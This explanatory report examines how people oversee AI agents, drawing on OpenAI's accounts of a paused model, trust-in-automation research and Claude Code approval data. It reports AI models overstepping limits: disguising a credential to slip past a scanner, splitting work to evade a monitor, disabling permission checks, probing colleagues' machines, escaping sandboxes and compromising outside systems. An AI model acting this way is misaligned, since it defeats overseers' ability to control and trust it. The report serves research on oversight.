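Many safeguards check an agent's actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones, asking the user to approve sensitive ones and allowing the rest. This works poorly if an agent can reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted actions. Banks have the same problem with customers who split a large cash deposit into several, each below the amount that triggers a report. No single deposit looks suspicious, so the bank has to look at the whole series.

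In another of OpenAI's July examples, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. An automated scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but OpenAI would not have approved the outcome.

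The model wrote in its messages to the user, as well as in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone read those messages in time, which becomes less likely the longer an agent works alone.

Before the July failures, which OpenAI calls novel, the March monitor had caught an agent splitting up its work so that no part looked suspicious. Months later, OpenAI's pre-deployment tests still didn't capture similar behaviour in the new model. Catching misconduct in real use improves later tests only if someone turns the incident into a test that works on the next model.

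### The pause and the replay

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it.

OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents. The company says that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures.

OpenAI also trained the model to follow instructions better over long sessions. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and that training them to remember kept their conduct aligned for longer. This could help when a model loses track of a rule, but it seems less relevant to the scanner incident, in which the model described how it was getting round the restriction.

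The company then added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory while the agent is working. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a constraint, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The March monitor sent cases to specialist teams after the session. Pausing a session can prevent damage, but the user, who knows the task best, is also waiting for the work and has the most to gain from dismissing the alert. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

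To check the new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, and it describes three cases:

- The model started another copy of a coding agent with its permission checks switched off, although the task didn't require this.
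- After finding that a resource had disappeared, the model began exploring other machines belonging to the same user. It also tried, without success, to get into machines belonging to other employees, and had no good reason to do so.
- When its commands kept hanging, the model issued one that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

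"Low severity" seems too mild a description of the model's conduct in the last two cases. The model tried to enter colleagues' machines and to run a shutdown command, and both attempts failed. Measuring severity by actual damage helps in deciding how urgently to respond, but what an agent tried to do matters more for judging whether it can be trusted.

The replay is also a limited test. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay measures how well they handle familiar problems. The model may not have repeated its original actions either, because its behaviour varies between runs and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly.

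By the July report, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI relies on those same safeguards for much of its monitoring, so it may have missed some cases. It had made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often. It says this hasn't weakened the protection.

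### How far the July case supports real use over tests

OpenAI concludes that deployment reveals behaviour that pre-deployment tests miss. The case is weaker evidence for this than OpenAI suggests, because the public code submission happened during an internal evaluation, with no employee working alongside the model on a shared project. The scanner incident also involved an evaluation's servers, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as part of anyone's ordinary work. The clearest examples from everyday use are the milder ones from the replay, which used situations from internal deployment.

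The speedrun shows that an isolated test can expose this kind of misconduct if it gives the model enough time, a real obstacle and something to gain by getting past it. OpenAI was using the speedrun to measure ability and learned about misalignment by accident. The company says tests designed for models with shorter working times may miss what a more persistent model does. The gap was therefore partly due to how the tests were designed, and longer tests could close some of it.

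Still, unlike the existing tests, real use showed OpenAI which situations it needed to test. Similarly, internal use showed Anthropic how serious Mythos Preview's recklessness was, and a purpose-built test could then measure it. A variety of long tasks, with records that someone could examine, helped both developers, and neither needed months of collaboration between one person and one agent.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether a monitor, an employee or someone outside the company first spotted the code submission, though it credits limited, monitored deployment for its ability to identify the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says that models that have escaped their sandboxes have mostly done so to deliver or announce completed work, which makes the escape obvious. He says the company might never find out if a model escaped for some other reason.

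### The dispute over iterative deployment

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI gives a new model to a limited group, watches what happens, and pauses or withdraws the model if something goes wrong. It then turns the failures into tests and safeguards before widening access. The argument is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that faults are better discovered while few people are exposed to them. The policy depends on the company being willing to pause or withdraw a model. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon saw the pause as a good sign, because the company had withdrawn a well-loved system even though this slowed its own work.

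Mowshowitz praises the pause and the candour of the report, and agrees that small steps can provide early warnings, but disagrees with what OpenAI did with the warning. In Mowshowitz's view, the underlying problem is that the model puts its goal above its instructions and the user's obvious intent. Better memory and closer monitoring may reduce the damage but don't remove the model's motivation to get round restrictions. Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that the model had simply forgotten it wasn't supposed to leave its sandbox, and writes that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they use each deployment only to patch the latest symptom.

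Mowshowitz also suggests that if this happens often, the developer should perhaps treat the training run as a failure and start again, because further correction might teach the model to hide its misconduct. Mowshowitz concedes that this is currently an unreasonably high bar.

Fixing failures one by one makes the model safer if they are mostly separate faults. But if they all come from a strong drive to finish the task, a fix for one situation may leave that drive intact, and the next failure will appear in a different one. The model would then do well on tests based on past incidents but remain dangerous in new situations. To tell which is true, developers need tests that differ from the incidents they have trained against.

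Later evidence from Astra is mixed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later gave Astra a test modelled on that incident, and Astra never took the opportunity to misbehave. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, was unimpressed by such results. Transformer quotes Greenblatt as saying that a fall in misbehaviour from a high rate to about zero looks like "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without fixing what drove them.

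In the UK AI Security Institute's own simulation of the summer's incidents, Astra did deceive people and act outside its task. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, but Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently in real use.

Other results suggest a broader improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a much broader sample than a test built around one incident. A halving is much smaller than a fall to zero, roughly as one would expect if some of the improvement were general and some specific to the incident. The comparison is loose because the tests measure different things, and Astra's greater ability to evade monitors makes any reduction in flags harder to interpret.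 Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI has also begun to ask for more evidence before its staff can use a model. For Astra, it introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more employees could use the model as a coding agent. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI thereby concedes that some risks arise before deployment begins, though the proposal doesn't replace iterative deployment. Earlier that month, an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment, according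 to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Outsiders have had to judge most of this from what OpenAI chose to publish. In September the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then published a reporting framework and six accounts of worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began giving four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) a role inside the company in assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

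## Laboratory studies of how people learn when to rely on machines

Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview harder tasks and checked in with it less often once they had seen what it could do. Whether that is wise depends on how well people learn a machine's true reliability by using it. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly with autopilots, plant controllers and alarms. People adjust their trust after failures they can see, but adjust it much less well when failures are rare or hidden. Most of the experiments involve machines that could not have aims of their own.

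### What it means to trust a machine the right amount

The standard account is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Researchers use "misuse" for relying on a machine inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do.

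Lee and See describe the fit between trust and ability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the overall match. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose one agent gets 60% of its tasks right and another gets 99%, and a user rates their trustworthiness at 80 and 85 out of 100. The user's average rating is about right, but the resolution is poor, because a large difference in ability produces a small difference in trust.

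Specificity describes what a user's trust applies to. A user with high functional specificity judges each of an agent's functions separately, and might trust its code but not its reports about the code. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as soon as the agent's abilities do. When a vendor updates the model behind an agent, a user with low temporal specificity continues to trust the agent as much as they did before the update, even if its abilities have changed.

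The account also distinguishes three kinds of information on which people base their trust:

- **Performance** is what the machine does, including its record of reliability.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why it exists. Between people, this basis of trust covers loyalty, goodwill, shared values and whether someone has a motive to lie.

Purpose is the hardest of these to carry over from people to machines because, as Lee and See put it, "automation lacks intentionality". A pump controller has no motives, so its purpose is whatever its designers intended, which an operator can read about in the manual. In Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted that purpose highly from the start, when they had little evidence of the automation's performance.

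When an agent is misaligned, the manual is no longer a safe guide to its purpose. Neither is a good record, which is direct evidence only of performance and which a deceptive agent could also have. People are still likely to infer purpose from it. Lee and See describe how observers infer a machine's process from its performance, and its designers' intent from its process. These inferences are reasonable for a pump controller.

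### How trust falls and recovers

Much of the evidence on changes in trust comes from simulated process plants. Muir and Moray, and Lee and Moray in their 1992 and 1994 experiments, asked people to run plants in which automatic controllers could do part of the work. In one type of task, the operator could run a pump by hand or leave it to the controller. The researchers introduced faults and tracked how these affected people's trust and their use of the automation.

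As Lee and See report, trust fell after a fault, though not all at once, and recovered gradually after the fault had gone. If the fault was permanent, trust went on falling until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe these changes. In its simplest form, such an equation is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

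where T is the person's current trust, T* is the level that the machine's present performance supports, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly trust catches up. To take invented numbers, suppose a fault has reduced trust to 50 out of 100, the repaired machine deserves 80, and τ is ten trials. Trust will then have climbed to about 69 after ten trials and 76 after twenty. Lee and Moray's version accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

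So people do learn from experience in these plants, with a delay. But recovery was sometimes incomplete. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the controller at work, so they had little chance to see that it had improved. High trust can also reinforce itself, because people tend to monitor a highly trusted machine less often, and their trust may keep growing even if the machine occasionally fails.

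A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and a machine's worst behaviour influenced trust more than its ordinary behaviour. A fault in one controller didn't reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This was sensible for a plant with separate controllers but may be less so for an AI agent, because the same model can write the code, test it and report on the result. A false report could therefore be a reason to recheck the code.

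When automation started out unreliable and then improved, people also trusted it less than its new performance warranted. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of students at Cameron University, who began by assuming that an automated decision aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid didn't warrant them. This is a problem for anyone working with language models, which can produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake.

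### Why reliable machines get less checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment on complacency, in which people check a system less after finding that it usually works. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

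The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

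The constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor, so the result is about steadiness as well as high reliability. People lapsed only when they had other work to do, as most users of AI agents do, since people usually delegate a task to free time for something else. Lee and See report that later experiments found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so it is unlikely to be just a beginner's mistake.

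Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment, which may run for a long time without failing. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), which Scerbo supervised, appears to describe the same two studies. Participants monitored a simulated aviation display while flying by hand, and in the second study the automation failed once in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which kept getting worse as participants gained experience with highly reliable systems. Monitoring was also worse when the monitoring task was more demanding, and among participants who said they trusted the automation more.

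Trust correlates with poor monitoring in Bailey's data, but that doesn't show that trust caused the lapses. Personality seems to explain them poorly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. Employers therefore can't count on solving the problem by choosing reviewers who distrust machines. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, treats attention as the central factor, which fits the finding that people lapse when they have several things to do.

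Together these results suggest how a machine's good record can weaken the oversight meant to test it. A new user checks the machine often and finds few faults, so further checks seem less worthwhile and the user turns to other work. The user then misses some of the faults that do occur, which makes the record look better than it is and seems to justify even less checking. The person with the longest good experience of the machine may therefore be the least likely to be checking when a rare and serious failure occurs.

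If users check a more reliable machine less often, they can lose much of the benefit of its reliability. Suppose a machine fails on 1% of 1,000 tasks, and its user checks 90% of the tasks and catches every failure among them. On average, one of the ten failures goes undetected. If a better machine fails on only 0.1% of the tasks but its user checks only 10% of them, an average of 0.9 failures goes undetected. The number of undetected failures falls by only 10%, even though the machine fails one-tenth as often.

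The psychologist Neville Moray has argued that reduced checking can nevertheless be the best policy, because a sensible operator balances the cost of monitoring against the probability of failure. In a simple version of this argument, a check is worth making only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the check catches a failure, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. If p is one in 1,000 and L is $5,000, the check is worth $5 on average, which would not pay for ten minutes of an engineer's time. On this view, some of what researchers call complacency is ordinary good sense.

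Moray's point is strong for routine errors, but it depends on knowing p and L. Users estimate p from the failures they have noticed, so hidden failures make the estimate too low. L may also be far larger than any loss on record. If the failure would destroy a million dollars' worth of data, the same check is worth $1,000. If a deceptive agent misbehaves only when it expects nobody to look, p rises as checking falls. A user then can't safely use the error rate from a period of close supervision to decide how much supervision to remove.

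### Experiments with language models

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, called research on how people come to calibrate their trust "rather scarce". Such research is still scarce for language models, and most of the studies are short. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users at a single point in time and called for longitudinal work. Some of its participants said they verified everything a model produced but also described accepting the model's summaries uncritically, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports. Other researchers have run joint missions with synthetic pilots and, in 2026, an experiment on approving dangerous commands. Laboratory studies that follow the same people and the same language-model agent for months are hard to find.

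*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests whether people learn a model's reliability. In its first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which acted as an adviser. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's original answer.

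By then the students had learned to rely more on an accurate adviser. Those whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% in the mixed group and 61% among those whose adviser had always been wrong. But even 61% was well above the 40% or so that the researchers expected from chance, although that adviser had been wrong four times out of four. One reason is that each student had felt unsure about the last question.

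Without feedback, people did not learn which model to follow. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people who received feedback followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. People who received none were no less willing to follow the unhelpful model, which was always wrong (48%), than the helpful one (38%). Much real work resembles the condition without feedback, because people often ask a model about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad advice may appear much later or have several possible causes.

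Jones and colleagues also asked students why the adviser had been wrong. Students in the first experiment judged quite accurately how often it erred, but those with the unhelpful adviser hardly distinguished error from intent. They rated "made errors" at 5.7 out of 7 and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" at 5.9, when the researchers had in fact instructed the model to mislead them. In Lee and See's terms, the students had learned about performance but not about purpose, even with immediate feedback on every answer. However, they had only five short conversations with the adviser, and a longer acquaintance might provide more clues.

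Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied agents that do the work themselves. They gave 36 people six Python tasks, in two rounds of three, and a coding agent to write the code. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

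Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing the results for their first three solutions. Feedback is a natural explanation for the improvement, but practice may have contributed, since every participant received feedback. Their confidence hardly changed. They had rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they failed to fix. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had caught a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

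Familiarity with AI agents made no measurable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This matters for extended collaboration because months of work with an agent increase familiarity but may not increase skill. In earlier interviews by the same team, one regular user of AI said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Another said of a system they had come to trust, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

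Experienced developers also take shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These habits are efficient when the agent behaves well, but they would not catch an agent that departed from its plan or a silent defect of the kind Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

### Keeping trust accurate over time

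Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent experience from turning into complacency. Lee and See first advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend showing people a machine's past performance and how it varied between situations, revealing intermediate results, and teaching users how reliable to expect the machine to be. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better, if people understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

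One remedy is to give people some of the work back. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. Afterwards they were substantially better at detecting failures than people whose automation had run throughout. A team using a coding agent could similarly write an occasional feature by hand, which would also help them keep the skill they need to judge the agent's code.

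Training can also include deliberate failures. Airports, for example, insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the benefit of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the effect is real, a single training course would do little, and an employer would have to plant failures regularly. Planted failures also prepare people mainly for the kinds of failure that trainers anticipate.

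Displays of uncertainty show people which outputs need their attention. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots used a partly unreliable tool for predicting the paths of aircraft. Knowing that the tool was unreliable helped them divide their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. Such displays work only if the uncertainty they show is accurate. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often overstate their success, so an agent's own confidence figure could make people worse at deciding what to check. A figure based on independent checks of similar past work would be safer.

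de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, bring many of these methods into one theory of how trust develops over months or years. Its central idea is "relationship equity", a running balance of the good and bad acts in a shared history. A team with a large positive balance can absorb an occasional failure, while a small failure can upset a team whose balance is negative.

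In this theory, the machine helps manage people's trust in it. It predicts when its conduct will fall short of what its human partner expects. If the partner trusts it too much, it can dampen that trust by warning of its limits, reporting low confidence or asking for help. It can also repair trust that is too low, perhaps after an unexpected mistake, with an apology or an explanation. De Visser and colleagues suggest that dampening may be especially useful early on, when people tend to expect too much.

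This is a reasonable answer to the complacency experiments if a machine's only problem is limited ability. An agent that says "I haven't tested this part" shows its partner where to pay attention, which a steady record of success can't do. But the theory is a set of propositions to test, not an experimental result. It also assumes that team members are "sincere and benevolent", which is in doubt when someone is judging whether an agent is misaligned. Its list of repair methods includes blaming someone else, playing down an error and denying that any error occurred. These might restore trust as well as an honest explanation would, and an agent that wanted to keep its freedom would have reason to use them.

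Relationship equity raises a similar problem. A partner who judges each new act in light of a long, happy history may dismiss the first sign of something wrong as a slip. De Visser and colleagues also predict that teams with more equity will rely less on formal work agreements, which can specify how closely members check one another's work. For human colleagues, this is often a fair reward for good conduct. With an AI agent, it would be safer to set some checks in advance and keep making them regardless of how the partner feels about the agent, especially for actions that are hard to reverse.

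## Claude Code users: how oversight changes with experience

In laboratory studies, people check a machine less once it has worked steadily for a while. Claude Code usage data show what software developers do over hundreds of sessions with a real agent. Anthropic runs the product and can link a user's sessions, so its figures are probably the largest published record of people working with an agent over time.

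In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users can instead turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works. Manual approval was the default until August 2026, so anyone who used auto-approval before then had chosen to turn it on.

### More auto-approval, more interruptions

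Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

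Anthropic interprets this change as better-targeted supervision. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when they need to intervene.

But the same figures could mean that experienced users supervise less. Someone in manual mode can stop the agent by refusing a request. Auto-approval removes that option, so interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent, and the interruption rate could rise even as the user pays less attention. Interruptions are also rare relative to how much the agent does. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, each user prompt set off about ten actions on average. At that rate, a user who interrupts 9% of turns does so about once in every 110 actions.

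Users don't seem to interrupt mainly to police the agent either. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. The common reasons listed don't include stopping a dangerous action, though some such cases may count as corrections. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the manual default pushes new users towards approving each step.

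Part of the rise in auto-approval may also reflect which users stayed, rather than changes in how individual users behaved. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably left or used it less.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is reasonable if the agent needs less help. But Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and success is weak evidence that the agent stayed within its instructions. The staff figures also cover a calendar period in which the models improved, while the figures for outside users follow each account's experience, so the two can't be compared directly.

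Users also object without interrupting. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, "user pushback" means that a user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Tang and colleagues cite figures from this collection showing that users interrupted in 5% of interactions but pushed back in 41% of turns. Much of the supervision evidently happens after the agent has stopped, when the user can see the result.

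Deciding between the two readings requires knowing how often harmful actions get past new and experienced users. The February study doesn't report this, but two surveys provide indirect evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. In 48 of 77 combinations of development activity and type of action, developers who granted agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a significant link. If experienced supervisors were simply moving their attention to better places, those who granted more autonomy might be expected to review risky actions more closely or set up more safeguards, but the survey found neither pattern.

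Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they became less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another described skipping review when a delivery was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

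Both surveys rely on self-reports, and 57% of Wu's respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. On balance, though, the evidence suggests that experienced users supervise individual actions less. They still steer the agent, but mostly towards the result they want.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Claude can present a plan of its intended changes before it starts editing.

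Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page explains that users decline a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change. Many of the 39% are therefore probably ordinary requests for revision rather than signs of suspicion.

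Even so, the gap fits other evidence about where people direct their attention. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Prompts from expert users, who are best able to judge each step, set off about 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices.

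Developers also step in mainly to redirect the agent. Wu and colleagues found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may be partly because risky commands are rarer, but developers can also recognise a wrong approach more easily than a dangerous option in a long command.

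Many users no longer see most permission prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

### One dangerous command per session

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

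The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that it had allowed. The remaining cases follow by subtraction:

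| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

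With more than a thousand testers, chance can't explain a gap this large. It is less clear whether the result applies to people doing their own work. The testers had no projects at stake, and a developer whose customer database was at risk might have read the prompt more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should if anything have made them more alert. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the complacency in the laboratory studies, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when the dangerous command would appear.

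A reviewer who refused everything would also have scored 100%, so the catch rate should be read alongside the number of false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's internal work, which suggests the check wasn't blocking indiscriminately. Anthropic gives no false-alarm figure for the testers.

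### A much better score on a different task

People can do far better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

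Several features of Yan's experiment made overreach easier to detect. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved. Overreach was common, so participants didn't have to stay alert through dozens of harmless requests to catch a bad one. The session lasted only 18 actions, and participants had already considered examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. How well people detect overreach evidently depends a great deal on the wording of the prompts, the length of the session and how often overreach occurs.

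Reducing the number of prompts was not enough by itself. Another group saw only the actions that a screening model referred to them for approval. The model referred ten of the 18, including all seven that exceeded the task, yet participants approved those seven 46% of the time. They may have found some of them helpful. In the group that reviewed all 18 actions, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. An automated check can flag a questionable action, but the person reviewing it may not regard it as a problem.

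### How strong is the case for automatic review?

Anthropic published the tester experiment to support a product change. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In the same announcement, it advertised that business customers using the mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The company designed the comparison and had a commercial reason to want manual approval to look bad.

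Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade any harm. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their share of serious cases would look lower even if auto mode were no safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

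In a less favourable earlier account, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from its own staff's sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Careful human review ought to have an advantage here, because users know what they meant. Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its experiment compares the check with typical testers, few of whom reviewed that carefully.

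Simon Willison, an independent software developer and commentator, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about a separate danger, in which malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file take over the agent.

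By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic still tells users that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

### What reviewers can learn about an agent

People examine plans more critically than single steps, so what a product has them review affects what they learn about the agent. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misread request or a needlessly complicated approach, but it can't show whether the agent will follow the plan.

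For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put a lot of effort into planning with their agents but rarely watched them work. One, who mainly looked at the plan, said, "I don't care what it does in between." They reduced the risk by mostly delegating small tasks and reviewing the results. This would be a poor way to supervise the long-running model that OpenAI paused, because its worst conduct arose when it met obstacles partway through a task.

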